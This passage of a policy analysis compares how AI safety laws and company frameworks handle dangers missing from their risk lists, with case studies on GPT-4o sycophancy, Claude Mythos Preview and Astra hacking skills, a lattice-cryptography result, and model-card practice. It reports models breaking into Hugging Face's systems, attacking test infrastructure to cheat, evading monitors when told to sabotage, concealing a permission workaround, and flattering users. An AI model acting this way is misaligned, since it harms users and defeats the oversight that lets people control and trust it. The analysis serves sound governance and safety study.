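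The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends state laws of this kind, arguing that mandatory transparency is the right start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good reason to let developers choose their own tests, but a weaker one for a closed list of dangers, because such a list is itself a detailed rule that legislators must keep up to date.

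### How the EU's code looks for other risks

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that what this means in practice is unclear. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, fills in the details. Signing is voluntary, but ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) calls the code the default way to demonstrate compliance with the Act.

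The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code that deals with severe risks. A developer that signs the Code must identify risks as follows:

1. It compiles a list of risks that its model could create for public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must draw on examples that range from major accidents to the concentration of power.
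2. In compiling the list, it considers outside research, what it knows about this model and similar ones, past incidents and near misses, and information from the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models.
3. It analyses the nature and sources of each risk and decides which risks are systemic. A systemic risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities, significantly affects the EU market and can spread at scale.
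4. It adds four specified risks, whatever the first three steps produced: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation.

To help with the third step, the Code lists 14 capabilities that might be sources of risk, such as learning new tasks and controlling physical systems. It describes the list as non-exhaustive, so developers can't treat it as complete.

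The developer must then write scenarios for each risk, test the model, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. It may go ahead only if it judges each identified risk and the overall risk acceptable. The developer reports to the AI Office how it searched for risks and why it considers them acceptable.

The Code handles measurement better than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which keeps a danger off the main list until staff can measure it. The Code requires developers to set measurable levels for the four specified risks, but lets them judge any other risk by different criteria if measurable levels would be unsuitable. Developers therefore can't leave out a new danger just because there is no good test for it.

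The procedure's weakness is that developers search for risks themselves. A company that searches half-heartedly may find none beyond the four specified risks. The AI Office can question the company's account of its search, but it needs enough expertise to notice what is missing. When the Code came out, the experts who had led the drafting warned that it was "nobody's job" at the AI Office to scan the frontier of AI development. They recommended a dedicated foresight unit and regular updates to the Code, for example every two years.

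### Open-ended testing under the Code

The Code also requires open-ended testing, which looks for unexpected abilities or behaviour instead of scoring a preset task. This could reveal dangers that nobody listed, but the Code requires it only as part of analysing each risk the developer has already identified. For example, a developer that has identified cyberattacks as a risk must freely explore the model's hacking abilities, but it doesn't have to explore what the model can do outside the identified risks.

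The Code requires testers to have expertise in the particular risk they are testing for, and it suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most risks and testing methods. It does not set aside any time for a general search for risks.

A team could still find a danger unrelated to its assigned risk. Developers must consider relevant information about the model when they identify risks, so the Code, read in good faith, would require them to add the new danger and assess it. But the Code doesn't state this step explicitly. It would be stronger if it required testers to report every unexpected finding to the people who decide which risks to assess, and delayed the release until those people had responded.

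### How a new ability could inherit an old clearance

Like the companies' own frameworks, the Code lets some models rely on earlier assessments. It treats a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model more lightly. US regulators clear many medical devices through a comparable process.

A model can serve as a reference if it has completed the Code's full assessment and the AI Office has received the report. A model that was on the market before the Code was published can also qualify without going through this process. In both cases, the developer must know enough about the reference model and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

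The developer compares the new model with the reference separately for each risk. The new model must meet three conditions:

- After identifying risks, the developer does not reasonably foresee any materially different way that the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on light benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to that risk. The developer can disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
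- The developer knows of no difference between the models that could foreseeably make the risk materially greater, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has increased.

A model that qualifies does not need testing by independent outside evaluators for that risk. The developer also does not have to give outside evaluators free access after release or publish a summary of its report on the model. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the developer can also skip updating the report every six months.

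Suppose a developer fully assesses Model A, then trains Model B, which gets the same benchmark scores but has a dangerous new ability that the benchmarks don't measure. If the developer notices the ability and identifies a new risk, Model A's clearance for the old risks does not cover the new one. But if nobody notices, Model B can qualify under Model A's clearance for every risk the developer has identified. It then reaches the market without the outside testing that might have revealed the ability.

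The conditions provide some protection. The developer must look for risks again before it makes the comparison, so it can't just copy Model A's list. It must also leave a safety margin for measurement errors and missing information. If a developer learns of a material change in a released model's abilities, including one caused by new tools, it has a reason to update the report. If it made the change deliberately, it must finish a full assessment before releasing the changed version. These rules work well for differences that the developer knows about or can foresee, but they offer much less protection against an ability that nobody expected.

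Small increases could also build up over several releases. If a developer treats a 2-point rise on a benchmark as minor and compares each new model with the previous one, ten releases could raise the score by 20 points without any single rise counting as more than minor. If it compares all ten with Model A instead, the last can score at most 2 points above Model A for the rise to count as minor. The Code seems to favour the second approach, because a reference model released after the Code must have completed the full assessment. It would be safer to state explicitly that a model cleared by comparison can't become a reference for the next one.

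If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. The Code does not automatically require the developer to withdraw the newer model during that time, though other rules would apply if its risks were unacceptable.

### Federal testing in the United States

Federal testing is voluntary and covers fewer dangers than California's law or the EU's code. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an executive order of June 2, lets developers give the government early access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified benchmark of advanced cyber capabilities, so a model that is poor at hacking is not covered even if it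 is dangerous in other ways.

CAISI, a federal standards centre, also tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), its work focuses on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

The government finalised its framework for early access in August but did not publish it, so outsiders can't check whether it has any procedure for other dangers. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered.

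Officials can also act without using the framework. The Brennan Center (2026) reports that in June, shortly after the president signed the order, the federal government banned foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. This discretion could help with an unlisted danger, because officials don't have to wait for someone to add a category. But somebody in government has to notice the danger first, and companies can't easily predict what will prompt a ban.

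### What is enforceable now

As of December 5, 2026, California's law and the EU's AI Act are both in force. According to GPAI Safeguards, the EU's grace period ended on August 2, 2026, after which the AI Office could enforce duties that had applied since August 2025. The Code is still voluntary, but a company that hasn't signed it must show another way that it meets the Act's requirements.

| Rules | Status | Must developers search for unlisted risks? |
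|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation | No |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Act enforceable, Code voluntary | Yes, if they sign the Code |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | No |
| US federal testing | Voluntary | No |

New York is preparing to enforce its law. It opened registration for developers in November, and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a new team will enforce the law.

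### How manipulation returned to OpenAI's list

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, but its Frontier Governance Framework, written to meet these laws, covers harmful manipulation. OpenAI almost certainly added the category back because of the EU's Code, since California's law doesn't mention manipulation. The new framework has the same four categories as the Code, and its descriptions of cyberattacks and weapons closely follow the Code's wording.

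OpenAI describes manipulation differently from the Code. The Code refers to distorting people's behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. OpenAI mentions behaviour but not beliefs, and its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. A model that manipulated one head of government would clearly fit the Code's description, but would fit OpenAI's less obviously.

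OpenAI has also done less to assess manipulation than the other three risks. It estimates the likelihood and severity of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but says its work on manipulation is still at an early stage. The Code requires measurable levels for all four risks, including at least one that the model has not reached, but OpenAI's published framework has none for manipulation. That framework is a summary of the version that goes to the AI Office, which may contain more.

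The law therefore led OpenAI to put manipulation back on one of its own lists, but did not produce a way to test for it. The Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI still treats as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, still leaves manipulation out. California can penalise a large developer for breaking its own legally required framework. OpenAI has designated the Frontier Governance Framework as that framework, so a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework may be harder to enforce.

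Manipulation was also easy for lawmakers to add, because OpenAI had already listed persuasion in 2023. A law can make every company consider a danger that some would rather leave out, but its drafters have to know about the danger first. The EU relies on developers to look for risks that aren't named, and OpenAI's published framework lists only the four risks that the Code already named.

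## What happened when AI models went beyond their developers' lists?

Several times since April 2025, an AI developer has had to decide what to do about a model whose behaviour or abilities its safety framework did not cover. This section describes three such cases and, for comparison, two that involved dangers already on the developer's list. In one of those two, OpenAI's Astra had a listed ability, and the company acted on it. In the other, which comes last, Anthropic had failed to apply its own safeguard everywhere.

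| Case | Date | Threshold in the developer's framework? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flatters its users | April 2025 | No | Released, then withdrawn within days |
| Claude Mythos Preview finds and exploits software flaws | April 2026 | No | Withheld from general release |
| Astra finds and exploits software flaws | August 2026 | Yes | Delayed, then released with limits |
| An internal Claude model finds an attack on encryption | November 2026 | No | Results published, with outside review |
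| Biological-weapons filters missing for contractors | August 2026 | Yes | Gap disclosed by the company |

### GPT-4o's flattery

A sycophantic model wins its user's approval by flattering or agreeing with them instead of giving better answers. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes such models as exploiting quirks in the people who rate their responses. In late April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, an update made the model behind it, GPT-4o, noticeably more sycophantic.

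OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company ran before a model update. Automated tests measured maths, coding, chat quality and personality. Experienced staff talked to the model in what they called "vibe checks". Safety tests, which could block a launch, dealt mostly with malicious users. Finally, a small number of users tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product.

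None of these checks specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but OpenAI had not yet made that work part of its launch process.

The Preparedness Framework didn't cover sycophancy either. OpenAI had removed persuasion from it nine days before the rollout began. The old category might not have helped, though, since a sycophantic model mostly confirms what people already believe. The framework's rule for incremental updates would also have missed the problem, because it covers unexpected rises in capability and not changes in how GPT-4o tended to behave.

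The new version of ChatGPT validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg example in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them.

OpenAI traced the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

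Before launch, some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, although nobody had specifically asked them to look for sycophancy. But the automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. OpenAI launched the model based on these results despite the concerns of a few experienced testers, and later called this "the wrong call".

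The A/B test was poor evidence on this question because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that had helped cause the problem. A model trained to please users was likely to do well on it.

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, early use and feedback had made the problem clear, and that night staff changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

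OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback and did not mention the testers' doubts. Willison (2025), a software developer, called it "relatively thin" but was delighted with the fuller account that followed, in which OpenAI first disclosed that it had received a warning before launch.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to give hands-on testing more weight. It also said it would treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the metrics looked good and the only evidence of a problem was qualitative.

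The sycophancy tests address one problem. The rule about qualitative evidence could do more, because it lets testers stop a launch over a problem that nobody has a test for. OpenAI did not explain how strong testers' doubts would have to be to stop a launch, or how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out to be fine. If such false alarms are common, a company that acted on every doubt would release very little.

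### Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skills

Anthropic identified hacking as a possible danger well before it built Mythos Preview. In May 2025, version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy put cyber operations on a separate list of capabilities that needed investigation. The entry covered models that could significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, for example by finding new chains of software flaws.

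Anthropic did not set a threshold for cyber capabilities, partly because they might also help defenders. Instead, it promised to test for them and to consider tiered access, in which trusted users can do more than the public. Version 3.1 of the policy, which took effect five days before the company announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, also had no cyber threshold. By July, Anthropic knew what the model could do, but version 3.4 of the policy still had no such threshold.

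Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports that the model could find zero-days, flaws that a program's makers don't know about, in major operating systems and web browsers. In many cases it also turned them into working attacks, with very little human guidance. The tests gave a more detailed picture:

- Mythos Preview solved all 35 hacking challenges that Anthropic used from Cybench, a public benchmark, in every one of ten attempts at each.
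- On CyberGym, which asks a model to reproduce known flaws in real software from a description, it scored 0.83. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.67.
- In a test on part of the Firefox browser, it exploited four different bugs well enough to run its own code. Opus 4.6 could use only one of them, and not reliably.
- It completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours. No other frontier model had done so.

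Some of these tests were easier than real attacks. The Firefox test left out the browser's sandbox, which limits the damage from a successful attack. Outside testers concluded only that the model could attack small networks with weak security.

Anthropic's testers noticed the leap in ability, but the fixed benchmarks had become little help in measuring it. Once a model gets every question right on a test like Cybench, the score can't show whether it is slightly or vastly better than the test requires. The company had already begun to focus on real software, where the model's results were much more alarming.

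Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners that maintain important software, for use in finding and fixing flaws. The company wrote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". In the same document, it assessed the model against the policy's four threat models and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. In the policy, "catastrophic" refers only to the most extreme harms, such as threats to humanity's existence or the destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic's main safety framework therefore did not require it to withhold a model that it considered too dangerous for general release.

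This was the first time Anthropic had published a system card without making the model generally available. The company monitored its partners' use of the model for three levels of risk, from work that is nearly always malicious, such as writing computer worms, to work that is usually harmless. It didn't automatically block any of this work, because defenders might need to do it, but it planned to block the most dangerous uses in future public models.

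Anthropic's decision can be read as a failure of the list. The policy would not have stopped the company from releasing the model to everyone. If managers who were less cautious, or under more commercial pressure, had done so, outsiders could not have accused them of breaking a promise. The policy also set no level of hacking skill at which Anthropic would have to restrict its next model.

OpenAI's framework shows what such a rule might have looked like. It puts a model at the High level if the model can automate the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant flaws, which Mythos Preview appears able to do. The framework requires adequate safeguards before a model at that level is released.

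The other reading is that judgement worked alongside the list as intended. Anthropic had been testing for hacking skills separately from its thresholds, and tiered access was the response it had suggested in 2025. A simple threshold might have led it to withhold the model from everyone, including the defenders who could use it to fix flaws before attackers found them.

The second reading explains this decision better, because people looked at what the model could do and acted sensibly. The first is more relevant to future releases, because outsiders can't rely on a company to make good decisions that it is free not to make. Mythos Preview is also a fairly easy test of a fixed list, since Anthropic had named this ability almost a year earlier. Its staff knew what to look for and already included specialists who could recognise it.

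### Astra's hacking skills

OpenAI faced a similar ability four months later, but its framework had thresholds for cyberattack. A model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

The framework required OpenAI to stop developing a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached this level, but it had not done so by the time it tested Astra.

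OpenAI published the warning on August 7, 2026, after only a few days of evaluations. Staff had reached their conclusion the night before. OpenAI continued the work on Astra that already met the stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as slowing development until the right safeguards were in place.

That is less than the complete halt in the framework. Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on whether being unable to rule out the Critical level counts as reaching it, and on whether the stricter controls were the safeguards the rule called for. Outsiders can't easily judge the second point, because the company had not published a standard for Critical safeguards in advance. It placed Astra at Critical and declared the safeguards sufficient in the same announcement.

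Another event makes it harder to tell how much the threshold mattered. Shortly before the Astra finding, a different unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The break-in happened while AI agents were running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every training run and evaluation in which models used tools.

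OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and later linked this pause to the Hugging Face incident. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28. Some of the delay would therefore probably have happened without the Critical threshold, though that threshold did lead the company to apply its strictest security rules to Astra.

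OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the company's tests, in which experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard tools, then supervised it without offering any ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break into a browser, but the experts found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

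OpenAI still had to interpret the evidence. In tests by Irregular, an outside security company, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra did not successfully attack any fully hardened targets, and it failed all seven of the hardest challenges. OpenAI could have argued that a few successes did not amount to "many" well-defended systems, but it chose the more cautious interpretation.

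As at Anthropic, some of the old tests had stopped being useful, and OpenAI had retired two that it used for the High level because models were doing too well on them. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but some of the flaws may have been in its training data. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different known flaw and used that instead. OpenAI built a new version of the benchmark from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. OpenAI had a reason to keep replacing its tests because cyberattack was on its list, but its earlier tests would not have been enough.

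The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the safeguards, and company leaders decided they were sufficient. OpenAI released Astra on September 3 but initially limited access to its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. In one test, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack other systems on its own initiative, as the model in the Hugging Face incident had. It gave models very hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests without its production safeguards, while Astra never did. OpenAI later warned that having no failures in such tests does not establish that a model is reliable everywhere.

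The new monitoring system examines a model's reasoning and actions for signs of unauthorised behaviour. If it flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary during internal work, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. But when testers instructed Astra to carry out sabotage, it could sometimes evade the internal monitors, so they are not a complete defence.

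Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still rewriting the Preparedness Framework in mid-August. The rule for Critical models had therefore triggered a response before the company had finished working out what that response should be.

Between Astra and Mythos Preview, the model released more strictly was the one whose developer had no written threshold. Anthropic, which had none, kept Mythos Preview from general release, while OpenAI, which had one, broadly released Astra less than a month after its first warning. The companies faced different circumstances, and OpenAI may have had better safeguards by then, so the comparison is weak evidence of which was more careful.

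The threshold most clearly affected work inside OpenAI. It required the company to protect Astra during development, regardless of its release plans. Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview available for internal use on February 24, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's systems. That review was a new precaution, but a voluntary one. OpenAI's rule also gave outsiders a standard to compare with its conduct, so they can ask whether slowing Astra was enough.

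### An attack on lattice cryptography

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers of results that an internal Claude model had found about lattice cryptography. This kind of encryption relies on hard problems about grids of points in many dimensions and is meant to resist attack even by quantum computers. According to The Record's *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026), one paper describes a new attack and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. A computer checked the proofs.

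None of Anthropic's four thresholds mentions encryption. The closest, on automated research, covers fields where rapid progress could threaten international security. Cryptography might qualify, since the fields the policy lists are only examples. But the threshold requires a model to automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams, and one important discovery doesn't show that a model can do that.

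OpenAI's cyberattack category would not clearly cover the discovery either. Its Critical level covers exploiting flaws in software or carrying out complete attacks on well-defended targets. A model that used a new mathematical attack to break into a bank could meet that description, but one that only proved the attack was possible probably would not. Both companies list a related danger, but neither clearly specifies in its list what to do about a model that finds weaknesses in the mathematics on which computer security depends.

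The main result is an algorithm that would let a quantum computer solve certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. This means that the work grows much more slowly with the size of the problem than in an exponential attack. As an illustration, compare an exponential attack that takes 2^*n* steps with a quasi-polynomial one that takes *n*^(log₂ *n*) steps. For *n* = 1,024:

exponential: 2^1024 steps

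quasi-polynomial: 1024^10 = 2^100 steps

The second number is vastly smaller but still far too large for the attack to be practical. The real figures depend on details of the algorithm and the encryption system, so non-specialists can't tell from the term "quasi-polynomial" whether anyone is in danger.

Outside cryptographers made that judgement. A panel called the Cryptography Incident Review Group published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) in November. Anthropic's papers came out on November 30, so the panel probably saw the findings beforehand. The panel concluded that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, two US encryption standards based on lattices. It expected the attack to improve, but advised organisations to continue moving to encryption designed to resist quantum computers. On December 3, the US standards agency NIST said it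 had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

No threshold applied, so the decision to publish depended on judgement, as it had with Mythos Preview. This time, people outside the company assessed the danger and published their conclusions. Outside review was easier than it would be for most new abilities, because reviewers can check a mathematical proof without access to the model that found it. Cryptography also has an established community of experts who are used to judging whether a new attack matters. A company that discovered an unfamiliar form of manipulation would have more trouble finding people equally qualified to review it.

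The case also shows why reviewing models only before release may be too late. The model was internal, but a serious attack on widely used encryption could have caused harm if it leaked, even if Anthropic never released the model.

### Missing filters for a listed danger

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that traffic from contractors had not gone through its filters for blocking help with biological weapons. Anthropic had failed to apply a safeguard against a danger it had listed from the start and tested for extensively.

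Anthropic had described these filters in the system card for Mythos Preview. They are classifiers, programs that check conversations as they happen and block dangerous content. The company uses access controls to manage exemptions for some approved users. Contractors might have had good reasons for an exemption, but a missing filter is different from an exemption that someone has considered and approved.

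To prevent this, Anthropic needed to check that every route to its models went through the classifiers. One way is to compare total traffic with the traffic that reaches the classifiers and investigate any difference. A fixed checklist suits this routine, repetitive task. A longer list of dangers would not have helped, and neither would testers who were good at noticing strange behaviour.

The gap is a reason not to neglect known dangers while searching for new ones. A developer has limited safety staff, and biological weapons could kill far more people than most of the surprises described above. If it moved staff from checking filters to open-ended exploration, it might find more new problems but leave a worse one in place.

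### How much can these cases prove?

Five cases are too few to estimate how often models develop dangerous abilities outside their developers' lists. They are also not a random sample. People know about them because a company chose to disclose them or, with GPT-4o, because users could see the problem.

This selection makes human judgement look more reliable than it may be. If staff noticed half of all unlisted dangers before release, announced what they found, and never learned about the other half, the public record would contain only successes. The same would be true if they noticed only one in ten.

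The companies also wrote most of the evidence, and such accounts can omit important findings. The first of OpenAI's two accounts of GPT-4o left out the testers' warning. Outside testers examined Mythos Preview and Astra, but the public learned many of their findings from the companies' own system cards. The cryptographers' assessment is the most independent evidence here, but it concerns the danger of one result, not how Anthropic handled the model.

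Still, a single case can disprove the claim that a framework's thresholds cover every ability serious enough to justify withholding a model. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of an ability that had no threshold. The GPT-4o case shows that experienced testers can sense a problem that every formal measure misses, and that managers may overrule them.

It would take much more evidence to show that judgement can reliably make up for gaps in a list. People noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days because it affected ordinary conversations with a very popular product. A dangerous ability that appeared only when a skilled user asked for it could go unreported in a released model for much longer.

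## What has experience with model cards shown?

When testers notice a problem that no formal test covers, people outside the company learn of it only if the company publishes it. OpenAI, for example, left its testers' doubts about GPT-4o out of its first account. Such information usually goes in a model card, or in the longer system card that frontier developers publish. Developers have written tens of thousands of model cards, and researchers have studied which sections developers fill in.

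### The original form

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that developers publish a record of one or two pages with each model. They were responding to failures such as commercial face recognition systems that made more errors on darker-skinned women, which people discovered only after the systems were in use. A card would explain what a model was for and how well it worked for different groups of people. It had nine headings:

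| Heading | What the author records |
|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type and licence |
| Intended use | The uses and users the developer had in mind, and uses to avoid |
| Factors | Groups of people, equipment and conditions that could affect performance |
| Metrics | How the developer measured performance, and why that way |
| Evaluation data | The data used for testing |
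| Training data | The data used for training, as far as the developer can disclose it |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and combination of groups |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms and steps taken to reduce them |
| Caveats and recommendations | Any concern that the other headings don't cover |

The last two headings of a model card leave room for problems that its designers didn't foresee. Under "Ethical considerations", authors try to say who might be harmed, how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. If they can't, Mitchell and colleagues tell them to note that they considered the risks but that these remain unknown.

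The "Factors" heading also shows readers which relevant factors went untested. Authors list the factors that could matter and the factors they tested, then explain any difference. A sample card for a smile detector lists race and skin type as relevant but gives results only for age and gender, because the public dataset had no labels for the other two.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a model card's accuracy depends on its author's honesty, and they recommended outside audits and adversarial testing as well. They intended the card to be written after a review had found that the model's foreseeable benefits outweighed its foreseeable risks, so an author who adds a new concern to the card does so after the main decision.

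### Which boxes do authors fill in?

Hugging Face, the largest public library of AI models, adopted the term "model card" for the description on a model's page. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined 74,970 models there as of October 2022. Fewer than half (32,111) had a card, but these accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers then checked which sections the cards contained.

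| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly used model cards to describe how they had built the model, which they already knew. They would have had to investigate the model to describe its limitations. Cards for popular models were longer, but even these usually had no section on limitations.

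Some of the text was boilerplate. Of the 639 sections on environmental impact, 542 matched templates from tools that build models and write part of the card automatically. This automation was useful because the tools tracked emissions that few authors would have measured. Counting the limitations sections of popular models overstates how informative they were, because 89.2% included a disclaimer, such as a warning that the model was not intended for production.

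*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, July 2026) is a much larger survey. It used software to convert the pages of 97,940 Hugging Face models into structured records. The records included technical limitations for 16.7% of the models and an assessment of safety risks for 9.8%. The 16.7% figure is close to the one from 2022, but the two surveys used different methods and samples, so they can't establish a trend.

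The software also found a description for almost every model, but only 211 descriptions contained more than placeholder text. It found no statement of intended use or ethical considerations for any model. That is hard to believe, because Liang and colleagues had found many cards with a section on uses. Erfan and colleagues warn that how the software extracts information may affect which fields appear, so it may have missed text in the cards.

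Inconsistent headings make such mistakes likely. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, reviewed 100 Hugging Face cards and the documentation of five frontier models, and counted 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them. About 65% of the Hugging Face cards mentioned safety evaluation, a far higher share than in the larger survey. But this count included brief and superficial mentions.

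Developers may leave part of a model card blank because they don't know what to write. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 developers of generative AI for *Navigating Uncertainties* and found that they were unsure what to document, how to evaluate their models and who should write the documentation. It can be unclear who should write it because one developer often builds on another's model, and each may expect the other to describe the model's risks.

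### Does prompting authors help?

Giving people a form and some instructions does little by itself. *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2022) assessed 132 documents from Hugging Face, GitHub and companies. Hugging Face provided a guide to writing model cards, yet its cards contained about as much information as GitHub documents that didn't mention model cards. Only one of the 50 Hugging Face cards discussed ethics or bias. Across all sources, 35% of documents did, but fewer than 10% explained how the developers had dealt with an ethical problem.

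Bhat and colleagues then built a tool that displays the model card headings beside data scientists' code, explains what belongs under each, links to good examples and warns about empty sections before they export the card. In a trial with 16 people, eight used the tool and eight did not, though the researchers told both groups about the model card proposal. Three of the eight people with the tool wrote about ethics, and nobody without it did. Two of the three noted that the model used data on race and ethnicity, and the third also discussed how the model might affect two particular groups.

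The trial was too small to settle the matter. If three of the 16 were going to write about ethics anyway, chance alone would put all three in the group with the tool one time in ten:

C(8,3) / C(16,3) = 56 / 560 = 0.1

People with the tool also tended to add fewer new sections overall. They had about 20 minutes for each task, so the prompts may have changed what they wrote about without getting them to write more. The trial tested only whether people would address a topic the form named, which is easier than noticing a problem it doesn't name.

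Large companies also disclose more when someone asks them directly. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI companies on whether they disclose 100 items of information. In 2023 the researchers relied on what companies had already published, and the average score was 37. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and the average rose to 58. Each company disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 items.

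This progress did not last. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, gave 13 companies an average score of 40. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* points out that the fall is partly a result of new criteria. The 2025 index also included companies that hadn't been scored before. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped disclosing its computing and energy use, which it had disclosed in 2024.

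The scores also depend on how much effort companies put into answering. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six, including Anthropic's. Wan and colleagues found that companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher.

### Complete according to whose list?

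In December 2025, xAI came near the top of one ranking of AI documentation and at the bottom of another. Mamirov and colleagues used an automated system to score the documentation of 50 models, and xAI's models averaged about 80%. The Transparency Index gave the company 14 out of 100, tied for the lowest score.

The two rankings measure different things. Mamirov and colleagues assign 45% of their points to critical risks and safety evaluations, while the Index also covers topics such as training data, computing power and how people use the models. A high score on either ranking means that a company has covered the topics that ranking's assessors chose.

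Coverage was poor even for some of those topics. Mamirov and colleagues gave each of 50 models up to four points for information about deceptive behaviour, and the models together lost 148 of the 200 possible points.

Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to publish test results for their main models' abilities and risks, but often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. Without that information, readers can't tell whether a model solved a problem or reproduced an answer from its training data.

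### From two pages to 319

System cards cover far more than the original form did. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview runs to about 245 pages, divided roughly as follows:

| Chapter | Pages |
|---|---|
| Threat models in the Responsible Scaling Policy | 31 |
| Hacking skills | 7 |
| Alignment, or whether the model acts as its developers intend | 91 |
| Model welfare, or whether the model has interests that matter morally | 39 |
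| General abilities | 15 |
| Impressions | 20 |
| Appendix, including bias and child safety | 27 |

The extra length covers new subjects. Alignment and welfare together take up more than half of this card, and none of the nine original headings was about either. The alignment chapter examines specific incidents, including one in which the model covered up a workaround for a restriction on its permissions. Some of the original subjects have become less prominent. The description of training data takes up less than a page, and tests for bias are in the appendix.

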